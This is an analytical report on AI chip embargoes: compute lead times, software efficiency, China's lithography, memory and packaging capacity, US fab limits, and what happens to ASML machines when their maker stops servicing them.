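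Growth may slow further. Epoch AI sees some sign of this, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in the sales figures. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years, because each year's purchases would still far exceed the chips lost.

Some chips counted as sold are not yet running. Epoch AI calculates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and only about 12 million if it takes six. An embargoed country's working stock could therefore rise by 25% or more after the cut-off as operators install chips that have already arrived, though chips still at a foreign server assembler would probably never be delivered.

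### How long a lead lasts

Suppose an embargoed country starts with ten times as much computing power as its rivals. It gets no new chips and loses 9 percent of its stock a year, while theirs grows 2.5-fold. Every year the ratio falls by a factor of 2.5/0.91, or about 2.75. The lead is gone after

ln 10 / ln 2.75 ≈ 2.3 years.

The failure rate hardly affects how long the lead lasts, which is 2.4 years with 3 percent losses and 2.5 years if chips never fail. The rivals' growth matters much more. If their stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the lead would last 4.6 years. Better repairs can preserve a country's existing AI services but do little for its position against countries that are still buying chips.

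The United States' 72 percent share is about 2.6 times the 28 percent held by everyone else combined, not ten times. On the same assumptions, the rest of the world would overtake it in about 11 months. If other countries also received all the chips that American buyers would otherwise have bought, they would overtake it in four to five months. The shorter estimate is probably too short, because operators need time to install chips and chipmakers abroad depend on American designs and tools. If the United States responded with its own embargo, production would slow for everyone.

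China would fall further behind from the start. The United States already has about seven times as much computing power. If China's stock shrank by 9 percent a year while America's grew 2.5-fold, the United States would have about 20 times as much after one year and 54 times as much after two. Domestic production would currently narrow the gap only slightly, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is likely to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

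### Moving chips to more important work

A country's leading AI projects can keep growing for a while even when its total stock of chips does not, because most chips are used for other work. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply. The five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of that supply. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and smaller AI developers.

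A government could move some of these chips to its most important projects. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If the national stock shrank by 9 percent a year, a developer that started with 15 percent of it could keep up that pace for about 15 months before it was using every chip in the country. It would have to stop much sooner, because taking all the chips would halt other users' work, some of which also matters. Two or three large developers growing at this pace would use up the stock faster than one.

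Location is another limit, because chips scattered over many small sites are hard to combine for a large training run. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, yet Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. Technicians could move servers into one building, but it would need enough power and cooling for them.

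### Better software on the same chips

Effective compute is physical computing power (K) multiplied by software efficiency (A). If developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half as many operations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Effective compute can therefore grow even while K shrinks. If K falls by 9 percent a year, A has to rise by only about 10 percent a year to offset the loss.

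Recent gains have been much larger than that, but they are hard to measure. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. Better software explains only part of the fall. AI chips have become roughly 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a ninefold fall in price would be about sevenfold without the hardware improvement. That remainder can still include lower profit margins, and small models that are cheap to run because their developers spent more on training them.

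A 2026 estimate of a different kind is far lower. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of computing power grew about 1.8-fold. Much of that gain came from newer chips better suited to this work, which an embargoed country could not buy. The examples below assume that software efficiency triples each year, a round number between 1.8 and 7 that is no more certain than either.

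Whether a country with a fixed stock could keep up such gains is in dispute. Developers find most improvements by experiment: they train many models with small changes and see which do better. The experiments need chips. A simple model of the process is

growth rate of A = c · E^a · L^b / A^β,

where E is the computing power used for experiments, L is research labour, and c is a constant. The exponents a and b add up to 1 and give the importance of each input. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as software gets better. If E is fixed and L consists of people, whose number grows slowly, progress slows down as A rises.

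In the optimistic case, AI systems increasingly do the research themselves. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then varies with A^(b − β), and progress speeds up if b is greater than β. For example, if labour and experiments are equally important (b = 0.5), doubling A raises the total research input by 41 percent. Progress is then about 18 percent faster than before if further improvements have become 20 percent harder to find, but about 29 percent slower if they have become twice as hard.

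Sceptics can object that this formula lets labour replace experiments too easily. A million researchers sharing one chip would spend most of their time waiting for it. If each unit of research needs a fixed amount of experimental computing, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are in constant use. Some methods also show their value only in large models, so small experiments can't test them. Optimists answer that efficiency gains also reduce the computing each experiment needs, and that better researchers learn more from each one. A country could also take chips away from customers and use them for experiments, but this would raise E only once.

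It's impossible to tell from the historical record how much growth a fixed stock of chips can support, because hardware was growing throughout. OpenAI's computing power rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. No leading developer has had to work with the same chips for several years. Epoch AI thinks that if growth in computing power slowed, companies could still research and train new models with a fixed amount, but they would lose the main physical trend behind recent progress.

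China is the nearest thing to a test. Its developers have much less computing power than American ones, yet in October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models. So developers with fewer chips can follow closely, at least in that field. But they were still adding chips, and they could learn from the leaders' work, which makes it possible to match a result with fewer experiments than it took to find.

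The table combines these possibilities. In every row, the country loses 9 percent of its chips a year and gets no new ones, while its rivals' chip stock grows 2.5-fold and their software efficiency triples each year.

| Yearly software gain in the embargoed country | Its effective compute after three years | Time until a tenfold lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 times the start | 1.1 years |
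| 1.5-fold | 2.5 times | 1.4 years |
| 3-fold, the same as its rivals | 20 times | 2.3 years |
| 6-fold | 163 times | 7.3 years |

Software progress greatly increases what the country can do, but it protects the lead only if the country improves faster than its rivals. If both improve threefold, the lead disappears exactly as fast as it would with no software progress at all. To hold the lead indefinitely, the country would need a gain of more than eightfold every year. It would also have to keep its methods secret, which is difficult. In the Forethought essay introduced earlier, Tom Davidson points out that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce just by announcing its o1 model with one graph.

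This favours an embargoed country that is behind over one that is ahead. A follower can copy published methods and open models even when it can't buy chips. An embargoed leader would have fewer chips for making discoveries, while its rivals could copy its discoveries and run them on a growing stock of chips.

### Could the embargoed country outgrow the others?

Davidson's argument that the leading country could outgrow the others, perhaps to more than 99 percent of world output, starts from the idea that sufficiently capable AI and robots would let an economy turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. The essay's example is

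Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. An economy on this path grows at the rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

If growth accelerates, a modest lead can become overwhelming. Suppose one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's. At today's growth of 3 percent a year, it is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same growth path. Once both countries' output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much.

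Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow all the rest together. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72 percent. China could reach two-thirds with the same relative growth.

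The next objection in the essay is that no country is self-sufficient, and chips are the main example. The United States would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips. Davidson answers that the leader could accept a temporary loss. If an end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half and be on course to outgrow the others. If output was doubling every year or even every week, the leader would soon recover. It might also get a better deal by threatening to stop trading, or it could reduce its dependence gradually. Forethought presents all this as speculative, and Davidson is more worried that other countries would copy the leader's technology.

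The threefold figure is only an illustration, but the conclusion depends on every country losing the same share of its output. If only the leader's output fell to a third, it would need more than 75 percent of world output beforehand to keep a majority, and Davidson's 72 percent would become 47. Real losses would fall between these cases, since the countries imposing the embargo would also lose trade, but they are unlikely to be equal. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

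A threefold fall in output is also different from a threefold fall in new chips. If a country had been adding enough chips to grow its stock 2.5-fold a year and then could add only a third as many, its stock would still grow by 44 percent in the first year and 28 percent in the second, which would be tolerable for many purposes. But the United States imports most of its leading AI chips, so an embargo today would cut its new supply by more than two-thirds. The wider economy might lose less at first, because most of it can run for some time without new chips.

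Recovery is the more serious difficulty. An economy that has fallen to a third of its former output must double about 1.6 times to recover, which takes 19 months if it doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. But the rapid doubling in Davidson's scenario comes from adding AI workers, which run on chips. With F and M near zero, the number of AI workers can grow only through better software until the country has rebuilt its supply chain. The length of the loss therefore depends on how long rebuilding takes, and the country can't assume it will grow at its old rate in the meantime.

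Today the rebuilding would take years. Even adding capacity to existing supply chains takes years (CNAS 2026), and an embargoed country would have to rebuild without the foreign firms that have the expertise. If rivals kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the country's computing power relative to theirs would fall by a factor of 7.5 in two years and more than 150 in five. Davidson's reply could still hold later if AI and robots could do the same work in months.

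Gradual decoupling fits the equation better. The country would build up F while M continued, so that K never fell. But that requires other countries to keep selling while the leader prepares to do without them. In Davidson's main example the leader chooses when trade stops, whereas in an embargo that choice belongs to the other side, which has good reason to act while F is still small.

A reader commenting on the essay argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large head start in AI and the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. The reader also doubted that an embargo would work, since that depends on how much manufacturing and raw material a country needs to start an economy run by robots. They considered an example in which Israel led with 5 percent of the world's computing power, but dropped it because the United States had more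 than ten times as much and would catch up quickly.

Davidson replied that a leader would progress faster with the help of firms such as ASML and TSMC, and that ASML could refuse, wait six months and work with a rival. The reader thought superintelligent systems would respond to a refusal by stealing ASML's data, hiring away its staff or outbidding it for parts, and would build their own machines in less than six months. Davidson doubted that hacking would succeed, because ASML keeps knowledge on offline computers and in its employees' heads. ASML's factories also took many years of its suppliers' output to build, so copying them would take many months even with far more efficient methods.

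Neither of them had evidence for these times, which concern AI systems that did not exist when they wrote, but the difference between six months and two years matters a great deal. If the United States began with 72 percent of the world's computing power and the rest of the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the United States would still have about 61 percent after rebuilding for six months, but about 25 percent after rebuilding for two years.

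## What the chip factories already standing can produce

How far an embargoed country falls behind depends partly on how many AI chips its own factories can make each year. If no more foreign machines arrived but every machine already in place kept running, China could make about a million AI chips a year on 2026 estimates, limited mainly by memory rather than lithography. Under the same conditions, the United States could print the logic dies for several million, but it would finish very few chips because it imports its high-bandwidth memory and relies on Taiwan for packaging.

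### How many lithography machines China has

Published counts of China's lithography machines differ mainly because they cover different equipment. Shen Bo, ASML's president in China, gave the figure of about 1,400 in an interview published in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). It covers everything ASML would have installed there from its first delivery in 1988 to the end of 2023, including measuring machines and old lithography models that could not print an AI chip. The figure is also out of date, since ASML sold China roughly 250 more lithography machines in 2024 alone.

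Another figure, 600 DUV machines in China by 2025, is wrong. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) now carries a correction from ASML, which blamed a mistranslation. ASML aimed to be able to build 600 a year for the whole world.

China's capacity to make AI chips depends mainly on how many immersion machines it has. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates several hundred. The table provides a rough check by combining worldwide sales from ASML's annual reports with China's share of them, as reported by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

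| Year | Immersion machines ASML sold worldwide | China's share | Sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |

China bought about 185 immersion machines from 2021 through 2024, including the 15 to 20 that McGuire gives for 2021. A fleet of 300 would require another 115 from before or after those years. ASML sold about 130 immersion machines worldwide in 2025, so if half went to China, only 50 would have to have been bought before 2021. A total of about 300 is therefore plausible, though the exact number isn't public.

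China has also started to build its own immersion lithography machines. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports targets of about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Meeting both targets would add less than a tenth to a fleet of 300. Some critical parts still come from Japan, so an embargo on components could stop this work too.

### Buying ahead of the controls

The rise from about 20 machines a year to 90 is front-loading, which means buying more than is currently needed because controls are expected. In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its three best immersion models to China. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i, which was still legal, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, fabs can use the older model to make 7-nanometre chips, though apparently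 with much lower efficiency and yield.

Chinese firms also stocked up on other equipment, spending $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. This was easy, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, because the United States announces controls on a predictable schedule, and Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all. That leaves time to order several years' worth of machines. CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM (ordinary computer memory, also used to make HBM), stockpiled years of tools in 2024 because it expected to go on an American blacklist, but the United States then left it off.

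It is unclear how many of these machines are still in crates. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told Congress that Chinese firms either stockpile the NXT:1980i machines they import for older chips or divert them to advanced lines, but gave no numbers. Addison (2023), in *China's hoard of chip-making tools*, imagines the surplus in a vast warehouse like the one at the end of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, but gives no inventory.

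A machine still in its crate can't make chips until engineers, normally the manufacturer's, install and calibrate it. It might be more useful as a source of spare parts. The machines already installed have little spare capacity. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). To make many more AI chips on its existing lines, it would have to make fewer chips of other kinds.

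China's buying has since slowed. The country accounted for about 14 percent of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026, down from 33 percent in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. If an embargo began now, most of the machines China bought early would therefore already have been delivered.

### From exposures to wafers

The American Enterprise Institute estimated how much the 90 machines bought in 2024 could print. If N machines each expose r wafers an hour, and every finished wafer needs x exposures, the number of wafers they can complete in a year is

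W = N · r · 8,760 · u / x,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and u is the share of its rated output that a machine really achieves.

ASML rates most of these machines at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275, a machine that never stopped would make about 2.4 million exposures a year, and 90 machines would make 217 million. The American Enterprise Institute says that a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. If each step took one exposure on an immersion machine, the 90 machines could complete 2.7 million wafers a year, or about 226,000 a month. The institute concludes that they could support "several million" wafers.

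This needs three corrections, one of them to x. The institute says that a fab without EUV must repeat the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times, but not whether the 80 steps already include the repeats. If they don't, exposing 12 layers four times each would raise the total to 116. On the other hand, x could be lower, because many layers have features coarse enough for dry DUV machines, which work without the water. China has plenty of these, having bought 64 percent of ASML's dry machines in 2024. If they did half of the 80 steps, x would be only 40.

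The institute also sets u at 1, as if the machines never stopped or slowed down. Real machines need maintenance, wait for wafers and lose time on setup and test runs. A reasonable assumption is that they can run 90 percent of the time and average 70 percent of their rated speed while running, which makes u 0.63. With 80 exposures per wafer, the 90 machines would complete about 1.7 million wafers a year, or 142,000 a month.

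The last correction is for yield. Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 such dies. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that SMIC's 7-nanometre process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. The yield formula given earlier predicts that 57 percent of the dies would be usable, or 82 per wafer, which is enough for 41 chips. At that yield, 1.7 million wafers a year would supply the logic dies for about 70 million chips.

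The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Wafers a month | Chips' worth of logic a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 exposures, 63% of rated output, 57% yield | 142,000 | 70 million |
| 116 exposures | 98,000 | 48 million |
| 40 immersion exposures, the rest on dry machines | 285,000 | 140 million |
| 20% yield | 142,000 | 24 million |
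| Only half of the 90 machines on advanced chips | 71,000 | 35 million |

The 20 percent is the low end of what the American Enterprise Institute reports for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, so it is pessimistic for 7-nanometre chips. But newer versions of the 7-nanometre process may need more exposures. The Ascend 950 uses SMIC's latest version, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found that N+3 packs transistors as densely as TSMC's 6-nanometre process, but only through aggressive multipatterning.

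Fabs could also get more output from the machines they already have. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese fabs have been upgrading their immersion machines with reverse-engineered and grey-market parts to make the machines faster and align successive exposures more accurately.

### How much advanced capacity China uses

Even the output in the most pessimistic row is far above China's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Some of these use logic dies that Huawei had stored, so the number from Chinese fabs this year is lower.

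China's output of advanced wafers is also below the ceiling, but sources disagree on how far. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these numbers conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the newspaper Nikkei, which reported that the whole country made fewer than 20,000 such wafers and hoped to reach 100,000 within one or two years.

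TrendForce doesn't say whether the 20,000 wafers are per month or per year. A yearly total of 20,000 would be too small, because the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s among Huawei's chips for 2026 would need 26,000 wafers even at a 57 percent yield. If the figure is monthly, as seems likely, the two sources still disagree by a factor of about three. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output. Other Chinese fabs add little so far. Hua Hong expects to make only several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

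By the same arithmetic, Huawei's AI chips require little lithography. The logic dies for every Ascend 950 made in 2026 take 26,000 wafers, which need about 2.1 million exposures at 80 per wafer. An immersion machine running at 63 percent of its rated output makes 1.5 million exposures a year, so two machines could in principle print them all, or four at a 20 percent yield. A real production line needs more machines, because it has to process different layers at the same time and have a backup when a machine stops. But if the government gave AI chips priority, China could lose a large part of its immersion fleet and still print as many AI chips as it does now.

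Most of China's immersion machines are used for products other than AI chips. Phone processors, car chips and memory all need these machines, and Ball points out that every stack of Chinese HBM does too. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gives AI chips only a small share of its advanced capacity, because small phone dies yield better and make more business sense. An embargoed government could overrule that choice, but the country would then have fewer phones and other goods.

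Other machines might limit production before lithography does. A fab that exposes a layer several times usually has to deposit and etch extra films between exposures, then measure whether the patterns line up. American firms make many of the best machines for these steps and can't sell them to China's advanced fabs. McGuire says the five big toolmakers supply all of the most advanced measuring and inspection machines. A fab's lithography machines could therefore sit idle because it lacks the equipment to process or check the wafers. Counts of lithography machines don't account for this limit, so the exposure calculation is better treated as a ceiling than a forecast.

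### Why memory limits China first

Huawei's mix of chips for 2026 shows how much it depends on foreign memory. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR, a slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stored or smuggled | 430,000 |

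Only 990,000 of these chips could be built without foreign memory. Each has about half the rated speed of an H100, so together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s, compared with 880,000 for all of Huawei's 2026 output. The 500,000 figure overstates their usefulness for some work because their memory is slow. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, where slow memory matters less than it does in generating answers.

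Output of 500,000 H100-equivalents a year would still keep China's stock growing. With annual losses of 9 percent, a stock of 2 million would grow by 16 percent in the first year, far more slowly than the world's, and eventually level off at about 5.6 million.

Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both think a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip output more than anything else. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had enough memory for all the logic dies. Epoch AI's total for 2026 is higher than 300,000 mainly because it includes chips that use slower memory or imported HBM.

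In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) instead see SMIC's limited capacity as the immediate constraint. The two views are compatible if they describe different firms. Huawei is SMIC's main customer for advanced chips and runs short of HBM, while smaller designers may struggle to get any wafers. Using slower memory instead of HBM also shifts the constraint back to SMIC's capacity, because those chips need just as much logic.

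CXMT could make much more HBM by converting lines that produce ordinary DRAM. Patel and colleagues put CXMT's total capacity at about 257,000 wafers a month in 2026. They think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its DRAM capacity. The smaller version of the 950DT needs four stacks, so 20 million stacks would be enough for 5 million chips. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On that forecast, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would let Huawei make nearly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

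An embargo on machines could delay this. When Patel and colleagues wrote, CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its DRAM lines, and it was buying machines from Japan for a critical step, making the vertical wiring that connects the stacked memory dies. If deliveries stopped, CXMT could convert only the lines it had stored tools for. The 2028 forecast is therefore too optimistic for an embargo that starts soon, unless Chinese toolmakers can supply the missing machines.

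Packaging is less of a problem. China has several large packaging companies with decades of experience, and Epoch AI counts packaging among the country's strengths. Faulty packages still waste good dies, though, and Huawei's plan to join more silicon in each package would make faults more likely.

### What American fabs can make

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is the main American source of logic dies for AI chips. It has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. When TSMC announced the project in 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process of this generation, but the newer Rubin chips need TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which TSMC planned to start running at its second Arizona fab in 2027. That fab might never open if an embargo began before all its machines had arrived.

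Intel also makes chips in Arizona, on its most advanced process, 18A. Ahmad and Wagner note that SMIC's N+3 has slightly finer wiring than 18A as Intel uses it in its Panther Lake processors, but warn that this one measurement is misleading. Intel uses most of its capacity for its own processors. It could in principle make AI chips for other companies, but they would have to adapt each design to Intel's process, which usually takes a year or more. Samsung's older plant in Austin, Texas, makes less advanced chips. Samsung plans to make 2-nanometre chips, including AI chips for Tesla, at its new plant in nearby Taylor, but was still equipping it at the end of 2025.

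At 240,000 wafers a year, the Arizona fab alone could make enough logic dies for about 4.4 million Blackwell AI chips. Each chip has two dies of about 800 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for about 65 dies. SMIC's defect density is roughly double that of TSMC's comparable processes, so a fair guess for Arizona is about 0.07 defects per square centimetre. That gives a yield of 57 percent, the same as for the Ascend 950, whose dies are half as large but have twice the defect density. Each wafer would then supply about 18 chips. The true number could be higher, since Nvidia can switch off the damaged parts of dies with small faults and still sell them.

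The Arizona fab could supply the logic for 4.4 million AI chips, about three-quarters of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce worldwide in 2026. Its share of American demand is harder to calculate. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a forecast that American companies would deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, and 4.4 million is just under a third of that. But the forecast must include many chips from other designers, some of them much smaller, because Epoch AI says Nvidia sold only 4.5 million that year. Both shares assume that the fab makes nothing else, though Apple and AMD also use it.

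Very few of those dies would become finished chips. Micron, the only American supplier of HBM, makes it in Taiwan and Japan. At the end of 2025, it expected its new memory fab in Idaho to produce its first wafers in mid-2027. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, but would fabricate the memory dies in South Korea. If other countries withheld HBM today, the United States could complete only as many standard AI chips as its stock of HBM allowed. It could design chips around slower memory, as Huawei has, but Micron's existing plant in Virginia makes relatively little DRAM, much of it for cars and industrial equipment.

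Packaging is the other gap, because the Arizona fab has relied on Taiwan for it. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but they join dies differently, so Nvidia would have to redesign its chips to use them. Amkor, a packaging contractor, plans to start production in Arizona in 2028.

With today's plants, the United States could meet almost none of its demand for leading AI chips without foreign help. Adding memory and packaging plants would help far more than adding another logic fab. If the country could finish 4.4 million Blackwell chips a year, each equal to about 2.3 H100s, it would gain roughly 10 million H100-equivalents a year. That is about 70 percent of the 14 million it had at the end of 2025, and 20 times what China could make in a year with its own memory.

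## Keeping foreign lithography machines running without their maker

Estimates of what China's fabs can print assume that their lithography machines work 90 percent of the time. ASML's engineers still help keep them working, including in the advanced fabs. If ASML withdrew its engineers and parts, China's immersion machines would more likely lose output and precision over a few years than be badly degraded within one. The one-year estimate is the most widely repeated, but there is little evidence for it. The speed of the decline would depend mostly on the supply of laser parts. A government willing to shut down much of the fleet could keep enough machines running to print AI chips for considerably longer.

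### What servicing consists of

Toolmakers service their machines almost continuously. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' fabs because every hour a machine stands idle is expensive, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Much of the work is calibration. An immersion machine has to place each new pattern within a few nanometres of the one below it, even though the lens warms up in use and earlier processing has slightly bent the wafer. Engineers print test wafers, measure the errors and enter corrections. During scheduled maintenance, they clean the machine and replace parts that are near the end of their lives. When something breaks, they find the faulty module with diagnostic software and replace it. If they can't find the fault, specialists at the manufacturer's headquarters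 can study the machine's data and suggest a cause.

A service ban could stop some or all of this work. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the March draft of the MATCH Act, defines servicing very broadly, covering installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance practice. A ban using that definition would prevent an ASML engineer in the Netherlands from helping a Chinese fab by telephone.

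With good support, these machines last for decades. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) puts their possible lifespan at 30 years, and some fabs still use machines from the PAS 5500 family, which ASML launched in 1991.

Servicing, including upgrades, brought ASML about €6.5 billion in 2024, or 23 percent of its revenue. ChinaTalk says servicing machines in China alone provides as much as 25 percent of a toolmaker's income. That can't be right for ASML, because the company expects China to account for only about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026, including new machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

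### The parts that wear out

The laser is the part of a DUV machine most likely to run short. It is an excimer laser, housed in its own cabinet. High-voltage pulses pass between two electrodes in a chamber filled with a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine, and each pulse produces a flash of 193-nanometre light. The pulses slowly erode the electrodes, and the light damages the chamber's windows and the optics behind them, so the laser's wear depends more on how much it fires than on its age.

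By a rough calculation, a busy immersion machine needs a new laser chamber about once a year. Its laser typically fires 6,000 times a second, and exposing one wafer takes about five seconds of light, or 30,000 pulses. At 1.5 million wafer exposures a year, the rate used earlier for China's fleet, the laser would fire 45 billion times. Chambers usually last for some tens of billions of pulses. A machine used half as much could run for about two years on one chamber.

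Other parts wear less predictably, and many of them spoil the wafers before they stop the machine.

| Part of a DUV machine | How it wears | What happens to production |
|---|---|---|
| Laser chamber and optics | Electrodes erode, and light damages windows | Light becomes weaker or less stable, then fails |
| Immersion hood, which holds the water under the lens | Dirt and scratches disturb the water | Bubbles and stray droplets cause defects |
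| Wafer stage, which moves the wafer under the lens | Rapid starts and stops strain motors, cables and hoses | Layers line up less well, or the machine stops |
| Position and light sensors | Light and water damage their surfaces | Corrections become less accurate |
| Projection lens | Light very slowly alters the glass | The image becomes less sharp |

The lens rarely needs replacing, but it would be the hardest part to copy. The German company Zeiss dominates the precision optics that lithography requires, as CNAS noted in its April 2026 commentary.

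Without service, an EUV fleet would probably decline faster than a DUV fleet, because EUV machines wear out their parts faster. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to make the light, the American Enterprise Institute explains, and the whole machine contains more than 100,000 parts. Tin builds up on the collector, the curved mirror that gathers the light, and dims it, although a flow of hydrogen removes most of the metal. If a collector lost 0.05 percent of its reflectivity with every billion droplets, it would lose 10 percent after 46 days of continuous firing. The generator that produces the droplets also needs regular replacement.

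The most advanced fabs in the United States depend on EUV machines, while China has none in commercial use. If European governments cut off parts and servicing, the United States would already have much of the expertise on the light source, the part of the machine that wears out fastest, because ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops light sources in California. But the mirrors and the laser that hits the tin in the light source come from Germany, and American engineers would have to repair or replace those without help.

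### Where the one-year estimate comes from

A December 2025 CNAS article cites an unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert who said that ASML's machines need maintenance by the company about every six months. CNAS concludes that cutting China off would "significantly degrade" its immersion fleet in just a year. It gives no source for that conclusion, and doesn't say how many machines would stop or how far output would fall.

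Later publications repeat the estimate without adding evidence. The American Enterprise Institute wrote in April 2026 that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, but it cites only the CNAS article for this. CNAS's commentary that month again cites experts without naming them. ChinaTalk goes further, writing that "some experts" suggest all the machines would be inoperable within a year. It is unclear whether these publications rely on different experts or on the same person.

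Even if the six-month interval is correct, it may be a poor guide to when the machines would fail. Manufacturers schedule maintenance to prevent breakdowns, so the interval is normally much shorter than the time to failure. After a year without ASML, each lithography machine would have missed two scheduled visits. The effect would depend on what ASML's engineers do at those visits and whether anyone else could do the same work.

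A visit every six months is also hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's description of constant work by resident engineers. The expert may have meant a larger overhaul, with other staff handling daily maintenance. If those staff stayed, only the overhauls would stop at first. If they all left and nobody could take over, machines would probably start to fail within weeks, so even a year would be too optimistic.

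CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute both want governments to ban servicing, which gives them a reason to present a ban as effective. But CNAS also makes a good argument that doesn't depend on the one-year figure. China has a limited number of top lithography engineers, and time they spend repairing old ASML machines is time they can't spend developing Chinese ones, such as the immersion model from the startup Yuliangsheng that SMIC is reportedly testing. A service ban could therefore delay China's own machines even if most of the imported ones kept running.

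### The engineers would stay, but the parts might not

ChinaTalk, drawing on interviews with people in government and the chip industry, doubts that Chinese fabs would stop running if foreign toolmakers left. Most of the field engineers who service foreign machines in China are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire locally, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese firms. The fabs could hire these engineers themselves, probably at higher pay.

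They couldn't replace everyone this way. ASML may send specialists from the Netherlands or elsewhere for certain jobs. One ASML advertisement for a field engineer in Shanghai also requires candidates to be legally allowed to handle controlled American technology, which might exclude some Chinese applicants, though ChinaTalk questions whether many others would apply.

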